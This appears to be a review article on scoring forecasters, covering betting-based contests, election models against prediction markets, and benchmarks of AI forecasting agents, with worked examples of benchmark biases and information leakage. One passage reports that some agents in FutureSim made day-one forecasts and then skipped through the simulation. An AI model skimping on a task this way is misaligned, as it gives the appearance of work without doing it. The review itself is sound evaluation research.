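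Scorers can limit this problem by including a simple baseline among the bettors, such as the logistic regression that matched ESPN's forecasts in Yeh and colleagues' study. They also need to prevent forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because a model that gives an event no chance right up to the moment it happens loses its entire bankroll and can't bet on later games.

### Whether misreporting pays

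A Kelly bettor who cannot affect the price does best by betting according to their true forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors ignore their effect on the price, but in a contest between two models, each one sets half the price.

Suppose Bob really believes 80% in the first quarter, Alice says 50%, and they hold their bets until the game ends. If Bob says 80%, he buys at 65%. If he says 72%, he buys at 61%, and the lower price more than makes up for the smaller bet. His expected gain in log wealth rises from 0.054 to 0.066. His incentive to understate his forecast shrinks as the number of bettors grows. With ten equally rich bettors, nine of whom say 50%, Bob maximizes his expected gain by saying about 78%.

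A bankroll's value before the outcome is known is much easier to manipulate, because a bettor's own forecast helps set the price that values their bets. In the second quarter Bob believes the probability is 50%, and reporting that honestly puts his bankroll at $45.05. If he reports 99% instead, the clearing probability rises to 76% and his bankroll appears to be worth $53.74. But he has bought more bets at a price he thinks is too high, so he expects to finish with only $36. A scorer who publishes a running table would reward him until the outcome is known. The scorer can prevent this by valuing each bettor's position at the price the others would set without them. With Alice at 50%, Bob's bankroll would then be worth $45.05 whatever he reported.

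Prizes give bettors a stronger incentive to exaggerate. If nine bettors honestly give an event 60% and only the bettor with the largest bankroll wins a prize, the tenth can say 99% and have a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, instead of sharing it ten ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) raises the same concern about forecasting benchmarks, which can reward gambling over reporting uncertainty honestly.

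*Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies a forecaster who wants to be hired and may misstate forecasts over time to look more skilled. If the employer cannot use payments, the best test without a random element judges a single forecast at a well-chosen time. This removes the incentive to manipulate the series of forecasts, but it also discards whatever the other forecasts could reveal. Forecasters who publish for other reasons, and don't know that anyone will make them bet, have little reason to misreport.

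### Election models against market prices

Where a real market exists, a scorer can let a model trade against the market's prices instead of against other models. An imaginary trader buys when the model's forecast is above the price and sells when it is below. The trader is too small to move the price, so the model can't shift it by misreporting.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, applied this test to the November 2024 US elections. They used statistical models from FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, and prices on the exchange Polymarket from early August to election day. They covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

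Crane and Strumpf (2026) argue in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that the average daily Brier score rewards flawed models whose forecasts predictably reverse, as long as the temporary move is towards the eventual winner. Silver Bulletin's forecast seems to have made such a move. Its probability for Donald Trump rose for two weeks after the Democratic convention and then drifted back. The model expected Kamala Harris to gain temporarily from the convention, so it discounted her polls by one to two points and treated flat polls as good news for Trump. Because Trump won, the temporary rise improved the model's average Brier score. No market price moved the same way, so a trader who followed the forecast by buying Trump contracts and then selling them would have gained nothing from the swing.

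None of the three models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. The size of the profits depends on how much risk the trader accepts, but Sethi and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same across a wide range of risk attitudes. *Models, Markets, and Prediction Performance* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test in which a model made a modest profit against prices on the exchange PredictIt, and again in weekly data from the 2016 election.

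Crane and Strumpf ran a simpler test against Kalshi, which supplied them with data, for the last month of the 2024 campaign. A trader buys one contract each day on the side the forecaster favours and holds it until the question resolves. The table shows the profit or loss per dollar staked, before fees.

| Forecaster the trader follows | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House races |
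|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | −0.92 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −0.92 | −0.83 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| *The Economist* | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.07 | – |
| Polymarket's prices | +0.73 | +0.49 | +0.05 | 0.00 (16 races) |

FiveThirtyEight's success in the House races fits Sethi and colleagues' finding, but Kalshi opened those markets only six days before the election, and they drew just $236,000 in total. Traders can also profit because an exchange's rules distort its prices. Crane and Strumpf note that in 2020 a trader following FiveThirtyEight would have beaten PredictIt only on near-certain contracts, whose prices stayed too low because of fees and betting limits.

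The large losses on the presidency all rest on one result. *The Economist*'s model gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did every day, so the bettor following it bought Harris contracts every day and lost its whole stake when Trump won. Kalshi's average price for Trump was about 57%, so the same purchases would have earned roughly $1.30 for each dollar staked if Harris had won. The gain from following Polymarket also rests on that one result. Polymarket's price for Trump was on average 2.4 points above Kalshi's, during a period when a single trader was building a position on Trump reportedly worth more than $30 million.

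This test also ignores the order of the forecasts, and sensitivity to order is what makes betting attractive. Every contract is held until the election, so shuffling the days, each with its forecast and price, would not change the total. By contrast, a trader who adjusts the position each day can lose money on a reversal even if the final result is favorable.

### Why profit is not the same as accuracy

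Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how a trader's profit relates to the forecaster's score. One of the team works at Kalshi. For the Brier score and a yes/no event, suppose the price is q, the forecast is p, and the trader buys 2(p − q) contracts. If y is the outcome, the profit before trading costs is

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)².

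The bracket is the forecaster's advantage in Brier score over the market. The last term is never negative and grows with the gap between the forecast and the price. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can therefore still make money. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true probability is 60%. The forecast is further from the true probability than the price is, and the bracket averages −0.08. The last term is 0.16, so the average profit is 0.08.

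A Kelly trader in the same position would increase their money by 16% on average, but that average combines many large losses with a few very large gains. The money grows by 80% when the event happens and falls by 80% when it does not, so over a long series of such bets it typically shrinks by 25% per bet. Average profit does not reveal this overconfidence, so a scorer should rank forecasters by the logarithm of their bankroll, which does.

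Attitudes to risk also affect the test, because a cautious trader's results reflect a mixture of the model's forecast and the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes half of what the Kelly rule recommends behaves like a full Kelly trader whose forecast lies halfway between their own and the price. In this example, the trader bets as if their forecast were 70% instead of 90%, and roughly breaks even in the long run.

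With more than two possible outcomes, a trader can lose money by following forecasts that have a better expected Brier score than the market's. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a Kelly trader who does this loses 28% of their money on average. The forecaster gave only a 4% probability to an outcome with an 80% chance, and the market gave it 10%. The Kelly rule corresponds to the log score, which penalizes that error more heavily than the Brier score does.

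Gelman (2025), who also worked on *The Economist*'s 2024 model, raises a more basic objection to the election tests, which is that all the daily prices and forecasts still concern a single national election. As in 2016, the state races add little independent evidence. Gelman is fairly sure that his team would have done better in the test if it had adopted a colleague's proposal for the model, so the result could depend on one modelling choice.

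Gelman also notes that market prices respond to published forecasts. Once the price reflects a model's information, traders can't profit by following the model, however good it is, so the test measures what the model adds to the market. He expects markets to do better with unique events, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race, and models with new data of a familiar kind, such as another poll. He suggests that election bettors start from the market price and use the change in the models' forecasts to judge how far a new poll should move it.

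## Making AI systems forecast the same question repeatedly

In October 2025 the union of Nigeria's university lecturers began a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model with search tools, gave a 72% chance that the union would declare a strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of the year. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed a pay agreement in December. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) attribute the model's forecast to its treating the union president's threat as a commitment instead of a bargaining move. But their test took only one forecast per question, so it can't show whether the model would have lowered its forecast on 23 October, after the suspension.

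Every method for judging revisions needs a series of forecasts made on the same question over time, but few tests of AI forecasters (language models that state probabilities for future events) record one.

### Which tests record a path

Researchers can test a model live, on questions that are still open when it answers, or replay past events and give it only documents dated up to each forecast date.

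| Test | Type | Forecasts per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Live | One per fortnightly round | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |
| Metaculus bot tournaments | Live | Only until the question closes | Peer score |
| Prophet Arena | Live | Several, at moments shared by all models | Comparison with market prices |
| BTF-2 | Replay | One | Brier score, 0 to 1 |
| *FutureSim* | Replay | As many as the agent chooses | Brier skill score, −1 to 1 |
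| Forecast-Dojo | Replay | Three to ten, on fixed dates | Brier score, 0 to 2 |

In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the organisers release about 500 questions every two weeks, some from prediction markets and some about data series such as share prices. A question about a data series asks for forecasts for up to eight future dates. These forecasts don't form a path, because each date is a separate event. Short paths do arise by accident when a question returns in a later round. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, sampled 400 entries from two rounds two weeks apart, and they contained only 355 different questions.

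ForecastBench's leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)).

An average Brier score of 0.16 gives an index of 60, and always forecasting 50% gives 50. The index replaced an average Brier score in March 2026. For both measures, the organisers first adjust each Brier score for the question's difficulty, which on market questions they measure by the Brier score of the market price. Murphy notes that the index is not strictly proper. With a single question it equals 100 × (1 − |q − y|), which is absolute error rescaled so that higher is better, and it therefore rewards exaggeration. Because the square root is taken after averaging, this incentive nearly vanishes over hundreds of questions. In April 2026 the best AI entry scored 67.9, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 70.9. By November the leading entry had 69.5, according to FutureSearch,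 a company that builds forecasting agents and competes on the leaderboard. These comparisons are approximate because the entries answered different sets of questions.

Metaculus ranks bots by Peer score, and its questions can close to forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. FutureSearch gives the example of a question about norovirus levels on 1 August 2026, which closed before the company had the result. The forecast record for such a question leaves out the final period before the outcome is known, when most of the news may arrive. A spot score would give even less credit for revising than the Peer score does.

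*FutureX*, another live test, updates its questions every day, but new questions do not produce a series of forecasts on the same question either. Papers disagree about Prophet Arena: *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a test with a shared sequence of forecast moments, while *FutureSim* lists it as a one-step task. Both could be right if models forecast the same question several times but start from scratch each time.

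BTF-2, the test by Liptay and colleagues, has 1,417 questions and a frozen archive of about 15 million documents. It can detect a difference of 0.004 between two forecasters' Brier scores, so it is good for ranking models at a single date. Its successor, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions.

### When the agent decides when to revise

In *FutureSim*, an agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, the last of which resolves on 28 March 2026. Every simulated day adds new articles to an archive of about 7 million. The agent can search the archive, revise any forecast or move on to the next day. The questions have no fixed options, so the agent submits up to five possible answers with a probability for each. Another language model then checks whether any of them matches the outcome.

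The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps over all the answers, including the correct one if the agent missed it. Giving no answer earns 0. If an agent offers one answer with stated probability q, and that answer has a true probability p, its expected score is

2pq − q².

If an agent's answer has probability p of being right and the agent states p as its confidence, its expected score is p², which is never negative. If it states q instead, its expected score drops below zero only when q is more than twice p, for example when it states 50% for answers that are right 20% of the time. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, finished with negative scores when they ran in their recommended software, so they were badly overconfident, not just ignorant.

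GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer right on 24.8% of questions. This fell to 17.9% when no new articles arrived during the simulation, so the model did use the news. When it forecast each question separately, one day before the question resolved, it got 31.2% right. The gap suggests that forecasting in sequence makes the model less accurate. But in the separate runs it also considered only one question at a time, so poor revising may not explain the whole gap.

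In another experiment, all the agents started from the same poor forecasts, the first ones made by the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then improved by similar amounts, but none reached a score of zero, even though they could see that their scores were negative.

A flat path can also mean that the agent never looked again. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest of the simulation. The researchers stopped this by changing the instructions, but Qwen still answered only 36.7% of the questions. Comparing these agents' revisions therefore measures diligence as well as judgement. Lagging a market is not always a fault either, because the agent may have less information. GPT-5.5's forecasts of Nepal's next prime minister lagged Polymarket's prices, but its archive contained no social media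 posts.

### Forecasts on fixed dates

Forecast-Dojo makes every model forecast on the same dates, which separates a model's judgement from its diligence in updating. Ye and colleagues collected 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. They reserved 1,338 events for training models and 230 for evaluation. The evaluation events opened and closed between March and May 2026, and 190 of them have more than two options.

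The number of forecast dates for each event is the square root of its number of eligible days, rounded, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 25 eligible days gets five dates. The last two days before an event closes are not eligible, because news from those days might give away the result. Most evaluation events are short, so only 67 of the 230 have a fourth date.

Twelve models made each forecast four times under each of three conditions:

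- without tools, from the question alone;
- with tools to search and read the archive and run calculations, starting afresh on every date;
- with the same tools and a notebook that the model wrote on the previous date.

The notebook contains the last forecast, the open questions and a list of facts with their dates. The model can mark a fact as out of date but should not delete it.

The Brier score here is the version that runs from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5 and an equal split over four options scores 0.75. An equal split on every question would average 0.771.

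| Forecaster | Average score | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, no tools | – | about 0.769 | about 0.769 |
| Average of 12 models, tools, no notebook | – | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Average of 12 models, tools and notebook | – | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tools and notebook | 0.546 | – | – |
| Polymarket prices | 0.498 | 0.597 | 0.438 |

Research tools helped all 12 models, and the models with tools improved as events unfolded. Without tools, the models did about as well as an equal split and did not improve over time. The market improved faster than the models, so its lead over the average model without a notebook grew from 0.073 in the first third to 0.168 in the last. The best model's overall gap of 0.048 doesn't show this kind of change, which is visible only because the test records forecasts over time. Traders in the market may also have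 had information that was not in the archive.

Forecasts improved most when there was the most new evidence. Ye and colleagues estimated the amount of new evidence between two dates by counting the newly dated facts in the other models' notebooks. The models without notebooks improved by 0.071 per step when there was much new evidence and by only 0.007 when there was little. Models that recorded more new facts also improved more over an event. The correlation was 0.74 across only 12 models, and it fell to 0.60 when answers were matched more leniently.

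The notebook lowered the research cost of the five proprietary models by a median of 24%, but it improved the Brier score of only six of the 12 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but this seems to come from fewer failed answers, which fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. The test scores a failed answer as if it gave every outcome equal probability. On questions where the model gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook.

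Newer models have probably narrowed the gap to the market. Forecast-Dojo evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.132 on BTF-3, while the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120. These scores are not comparable with Forecast-Dojo's because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 on BTF-3's scale.

### How the choice of events and dates distorts the tests

Ye and colleagues wanted events whose outcomes were uncertain and whose market prices moved. To exclude events whose actual outcome had a market probability near 1, they averaged −ln(probability of the actual outcome) over the days with enough trading and dropped any event whose average was below 0.05. For a steady price, this means a probability above about 95%.

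Since the rule uses the actual outcome, it removes the market's confident successes and keeps its confident failures. Suppose a calibrated market gives each of 1,000 events a 97% chance until the result comes in. The rule drops the 970 that happen and keeps the 30 that do not. Among the remaining events, the market's 97% forecasts never come true, and an AI forecaster that had said 97% would look just as bad. A cautious forecaster who always said 90% would score worse than the market on all 1,000 events but better on the remaining 30.

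The damage should be limited to forecasts near 0% and 100%. This rule and another about price changes together removed only 45 of the 423 evaluation events that reached that stage. Dropping every event with a nearly certain price, whether or not the market was right, would avoid the problem.

The choice of dates creates another bias. Forecast-Dojo splits an event's history into equal periods and picks one date from each, favouring days with large market price moves and, to a lesser extent, days with a lot of news. The movement test works for dates fixed in advance, but picking the day with the biggest move requires knowing the whole period.

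Suppose a price starts at 30% and each day either rises 30 points, with probability 1/4, or falls 10 points, with probability 3/4. The expected change is zero. The rule selects whichever of two days has the larger move, or the later day if the moves are equal.

| Moves | Chance | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 | Price on the chosen day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 1/16 | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Up, down | 3/16 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
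| Down, up | 3/16 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Down, down | 9/16 | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The event has a 30% chance, but the average price on the chosen day is 31.9%. Movement up to the chosen day is 0.069 and uncertainty reduction is 0.062, so a perfectly rational price appears to move 12% too much. The bias disappears if rises and falls follow the same pattern, but on deadline questions a forecast typically falls gradually and rises suddenly. Ye and colleagues made the choice of dates adjustable, so a tester could use every seventh day instead.

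Dividing events into thirds also uses hindsight, because when an event can end early, nobody knows which third it is in until it is over. In the earlier two-day example, the 40% forecast on the first morning is the last forecast only if the event happens that day. A calibration plot of last forecasts would therefore show events given a 40% chance happening every time.

This problem does not arise when the agent chooses its own revision dates, as in *FutureSim*. An agent that decides to revise on Tuesday knows only what it has learned by Tuesday, so its next revision should still be zero on average.

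### A forecaster without a memory

An AI forecaster that starts afresh each day can be calibrated every day and still fail tests of how it revises its forecasts. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance of happening. Each day the forecaster receives a new signal, which points to the right outcome 80% of the time, and forgets all the earlier ones. It therefore forecasts either 80% or 20% each day, and events given 80% happen 80% of the time.

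After a forecast of 80%, the event has an 80% chance, so the next signal is favourable with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A forecaster who forgets the first signal will next forecast 80% with probability 0.68 or 20% with probability 0.32, for an average of about 61%. Anyone who saw the first forecast of 80% can therefore expect an average fall of about 19 points. A forecaster who remembers the first signal would move to 94.1% after a second favourable signal and to 50% after an unfavourable one. The expected next forecast is then 0.68 × 94.1% + 0.32 × 50%, or 80%, the same as the first forecast.

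| Day | Expected Brier score, forgets | Expected Brier score, remembers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.085 |

Over ten days, the forgetful forecaster's expected movement is 1.20, including the last step to the outcome, while its uncertainty on the first day is only 0.16. The movement test would indicate extreme overreaction, and Nordhaus's regression would give a β of −0.5, which also suggests overreaction. But the forecaster interprets each signal correctly and errs only by forgetting earlier ones. Users can correct for this by combining its forecasts, so someone who has seen it forecast 80% two days in a row should put the probability at 94%.

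The example is harsher than a real replay, where an agent that starts fresh can find the old articles again in the archive. This may be why the notebook made so little difference to Forecast-Dojo's scores.

Starting afresh still adds noise, because each run follows a different line of research. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, with the same archive. On 38% of the questions, some runs ended above 50% and others below. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.08. If an agent like this made a fresh forecast each day for 30 days, with independent errors, noise alone would add at least 0.37 to its movement. That is more than the total movement expected of a rational forecast that starts at 50%.

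*FutureSim* found that three models did worse without memory, partly because they abandoned sound forecasts whenever a search returned weak or outdated evidence. But agents with memory also came to treat their earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. A tester who finds a failure should therefore run the agent both with and without memory. If the reversals disappear with memory, the agent was forgetting things or repeating its research with different results. If they remain, its judgement is a more likely cause.

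### Revisions within one research session

An agent can also revise its forecast several times in a few minutes as it reads. If the agent is rational, these forecasts should still form a martingale, although the event does not change in that time. This holds even if the agent chooses when to stop searching, provided the choice depends only on what it has already seen.

Murphy built an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which writes down a probability, the evidence for and against, and its open questions before each search. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. In one of five runs, the agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then read that President Trump had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and moved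 to 65%. It stayed there for seven more steps, but gave 28% as its final answer because the site used static maps that take years to update.

A rational forecaster who says 5% should later reach 65% in at most one case out of 13. The last revision is also odd because no new search result prompted it. The agent had already found the information about static maps but only took it into account at the end. In the other four runs, the agent missed this point, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

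Writing down these beliefs raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4, the third model tested, showed no clear gain. On market questions, the standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030. If each day's forecast were a new run with independent errors, this would cut the movement caused by noise by about 90%. The agent also saw the market price on these questions, so its forecasts may be steadier than they would be on questions without a market.

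Despite the agent's name, the model updates its forecasts by judgement, not calculation. Murphy also tried calculating the updates with Bayes' rule. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not, and Murphy used the ratios to calculate a forecast. On 80 questions, the best version had a Brier Index of 65.7, against 70.4 for the model's own updates. The calculation worked best when the weight of each piece of evidence was cut to about a third, which makes sense if successive searches mostly return the same information.

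Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, measured such revisions over hundreds of questions. Their agent, DeepForecaster, decides when to summarise its research, and each summary includes a forecast. They trained two versions with different learning methods (PPO and GRPO) and compared the first and last summaries in each session. Brier scores here run from 0 to 1.

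| Version and questions | First summary | Last summary |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 229 from ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO, 126 from Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, 126 from Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| GRPO, 229 from ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 |

In the last row, the agent's average probability for the side it favoured rose from 69.8% to 74.9%. If a calibrated forecaster had given exactly these probabilities on every question, its expected Brier score would have fallen from 0.21 to 0.19. The agent's score instead got slightly worse, by an amount small enough to be chance, so the extra research made it more confident but no more accurate. During the final quarter of the process, PPO's scores hardly changed on any set of questions.

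In one session, the PPO agent gave a 98% probability that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a daily high of $189.33. It then noticed that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 45%. The price did not reach $188 in the period that counted. A rational forecaster who gives 98% should later drop to 45% or lower in at most one case out of 27. Chai and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such drops happen. The agent had also seen a market price that favoured no, and may have based part of its revision on that.

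### Leakage of later information

A replay only works if the model doesn't know what happened next. A model might know from its training data, so testers choose models whose training ended before the questions began. But training cut-off dates are not always reliable, and testers do not always follow this rule. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cut-off of January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events on their questions from October 2025.

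FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5 in more detail before adding it to BTF-3, because the model's knowledge cut-off of May 2026 is close to the dates of the questions. The model could not name the winner of that month's Kentucky Derby or Eurovision Song Contest, and failed three similar questions. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cut-off, and it made fewer nearly certain forecasts than most other models. FutureSearch found no sign that the model's knowledge included the outcomes, but more recent knowledge may still help a model do better research.

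Leakage through search is harder to prevent, because publishers update old pages and search engines misdate them. Murphy used four safeguards: a date limit on searches, a model that removed results with later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on websites that could reveal the answer. A second model checked the results that got through and flagged 1.5% of them, but at least one flagged result appeared in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. If each research session carried that risk independently, about 64% of paths with five sessions would include a flagged result. Some of the flags were mistakes, and a flagged page does not necessarily reveal the outcome.

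A fixed archive reduces this risk but does not remove it. In Forecast-Dojo, 58.6% of the articles have a publication date. The rest have only the date of a later modification or the date when a program collected the page. BTF-2's search tool sends each query to a current search engine and keeps only the results in its frozen archive. The engine's current ranking determines their order, and it may favour pages that later events made important.

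A fixed archive also limits the agent to what the organisers collected. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes FABench, which lets agents search both an archive and the live web, with a date limit on each. Agents can find more this way, but the test depends on the date limits working. Tests that give the model a prepared news summary have another problem, because the summary's writer may already know the outcome.

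The tests of revision cannot detect leakage. Suppose an agent forecasting 50% finds an article that reveals the outcome, moves to 99% or 1%, and is right 99% of the time. Its revisions average zero, its movement equals its uncertainty reduction, and its time-averaged score is excellent. One warning sign is a forecast that becomes nearly certain long before the market price does. A tester can then check for leakage by reading what the agent found that day.

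## Whether AI systems revise by the right amount

When an AI forecaster reads that a strike has ended, it might lower its forecast by five points or by forty. Nobody can observe the correct probability, so testers must compare the revision with something else. Researchers have used human forecasters' revisions over the same period, the eventual outcome, and the model's own first forecast. They have reported underreaction, overreaction and stubbornness, and some of the disagreement comes from their methods rather than the models.

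### Comparison with a crowd

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from yes/no questions on Metaculus with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated each new comment under a question as a sign of news, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of questions and news articles, with some questions in several pairs.

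Each model forecast each question twice. The first prompt contained only the question and its opening date. The second contained the article's date and a short news snippet. If p₀ and pₜ are the model's two forecasts, and h₀ and hₜ are the crowd's forecasts on the same dates, the test compares

Δp = pₜ − p₀ with Δh = hₜ − h₀.

It counts how often the two revisions go in the same direction (up, down or no change) and compares their sizes by averaging (Δp − Δh)².

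Yuan and colleagues conclude that the six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, often got the direction right but revised far too little. The claim about direction seems inconsistent with their results, because the models' direction matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases, and random guessing would match in a third. The models did better when the researchers simply asked whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, with the best one matching the crowd 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the question opened lowered the match rate of the two larger reasoning models by about three points, and showing them the crowd's current forecast did not help either.

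The claim that the models revised too little also has weak support. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that Yuan and colleagues never directly compare the average size of the models' revisions with the crowd's. The squared differences between the models' revisions and the crowd's averaged 0.023 to 0.027, a typical gap of about 15 points, but a squared difference does not show which revision was larger. If the crowd's forecast rises by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and one that rises by 20 are both off by 10. The best evidence of caution is that the larger models favoured "no change" when the researchers asked them for a direction. The smallest model, by contrast, often predicted rises that did not happen.

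Several details of the design make the comparison less reliable. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest revision they could make was about 10 points, while the test counted any change in the crowd's forecast. A model that answered 6 both times was wrong if the crowd went from 60% to 62%. Yuan and colleagues also rescaled the crowd's probability P with the formula

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(P / 0.5).

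This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 60% to 90% becomes a rise from about 57% to 70%, so a model that made the same revision as the crowd would appear to move more than twice as far. In the published formula, P is the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, but the models gave the probability that the event would happen. If the code follows the formula, a model that correctly lowered its forecast for an event that didn't happen would count as moving in the wrong direction.

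The two revisions are also based on different information. The crowd's revision reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the article's date, a period that could last months. In the main test, the model received one snippet. A rational forecaster with only that snippet would often revise its forecast less than the crowd did.

### The crowd or the outcome as the standard

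Yuan and colleagues deliberately score revisions against the crowd rather than the outcome. They argue that scoring by the outcome penalizes reasonable uncertainty, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance gets a bad score if it happens.

That is true of a single question, but a proper score corrects for it over many. The advantage of scoring against the crowd's forecast is that it is less noisy than scoring against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability of 50% and another is always 10 points off. If the tester scores them against outcomes, it takes about 385 questions for the expected difference in Brier score to reach the usual threshold of significance. If the tester instead scores them against a crowd forecast that matches the true probability, a handful of questions is enough.

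Comparing a model's revisions with the crowd's can mislead when the crowd is wrong, and using more questions does not fix this. Forecasters who copy the crowd and seldom update their forecasts make it slow to respond to news. If news justifies a rise from 50% to 80% and the crowd has reached only 65% by the date of the comparison, a model that goes straight to 80% appears to overreact by 15 points. The crowd is therefore a reasonable check on the direction of large revisions but a poor one on their exact size.

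In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured the size of revisions using outcomes alone. They collected 96,000 biological hypotheses that experiments had already settled, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model gave a probability for each hypothesis, then revised it as the researchers revealed the results of up to 16 related experiments, one at a time.

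They measured each revision in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because Bayes' rule adds the strength of each piece of evidence on this scale. Among hypotheses with the same starting forecast, they checked how much the log-odds of being true rose with the size of the revision. The slope, β, is 1 if revisions are the right size, below 1 if they are too large, and above 1 if they are too small.

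In the earlier example, news justifies a revision from 50% to 80% or 20%, which has a size of ln 4, or 1.39. A forecaster who moves to 95% or 5% revises by ln 19, or 2.94, so β is 1.39/2.94, or 0.47. A forecaster who moves only to 60% or 40% has a β of 3.4.

Igoe and colleagues found that language models overreacted. Their tests included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than the models in EvolveCast. These two ranked hypotheses fairly well, giving a true one a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than those of a constant 50% forecast, partly because their probabilities were too low on average. An open-weight model that the researchers trained with a proper score came closest to a β of 1.

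Random error in the stated probabilities can also push β below 1, because it makes revisions larger without making them more informative. If the variance of the error were a quarter of the variance of the justified revisions, a forecaster with no bias would have a β of about 0.8. Some of the measured overreaction could therefore come from inconsistency between answers.

### The slope as evidence is added

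Another way to use outcomes is to give a model more and more evidence about a resolved question and see how fast its forecast approaches the truth. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, call this sequence of evidence an evidence ladder. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold, all resolved after the models' training ended.

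Each ladder has four levels: no context, neutral background, a short summary of evidence, and further facts with analysis. The model forecasts three times at each level, and the researchers average the answers. They then calculate a, the probability that the average forecast gives to what actually happened. With a₀ to a₃ as the values at the four levels, the fitted slope is

[3(a₃ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁)] / 10.

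Jenkins and Cardei show that this slope depends on where a model starts. If the forecast never moves away from the truth, the steepest slope comes from staying at a₀ for two levels and then jumping to 100%. Both differences in the formula then equal 1 − a₀, so the slope cannot exceed

0.4 × (1 − a₀).

A model that starts by giving the truth a 50% probability can have a slope of up to 0.20 per level. One that starts at 90% can reach only 0.04, however well it handles the evidence. Ranking models by slope therefore favours those whose first forecasts are less accurate.

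The limit had little effect on these seven models. They started between 50% and 58%, so their maximum slopes ranged only from 0.17 to 0.20, and their actual slopes were far smaller. The starting point made more difference when Jenkins and Cardei compared individual forecasts. On average, a forecast that approached the truth 10 points per level faster over the first three levels ended with a Brier score about 0.05 lower. Among forecasts with equally good starting scores, the advantage was about 0.17. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that part of this advantage is unsurprising, because a forecast near the truth at the third level tends to be near it at the fourth.

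The slope also rewards exaggeration, even after adjusting for the starting point, because the probability given to what happened is one minus the absolute error. The table shows this for the three forecasters in the 50/80/20 example.

| Forecaster | Forecast after the news | Average probability given to the truth | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% or 20% | 68% | 0.160 |
| Overreacts | 95% or 5% | 77% | 0.183 |
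| Underreacts | 60% or 40% | 56% | 0.200 |

All three started at 50%, so the one that overreacts has the steepest slope. A steep slope can mean that a model uses evidence well or that it becomes overconfident, and only a proper score can tell which.

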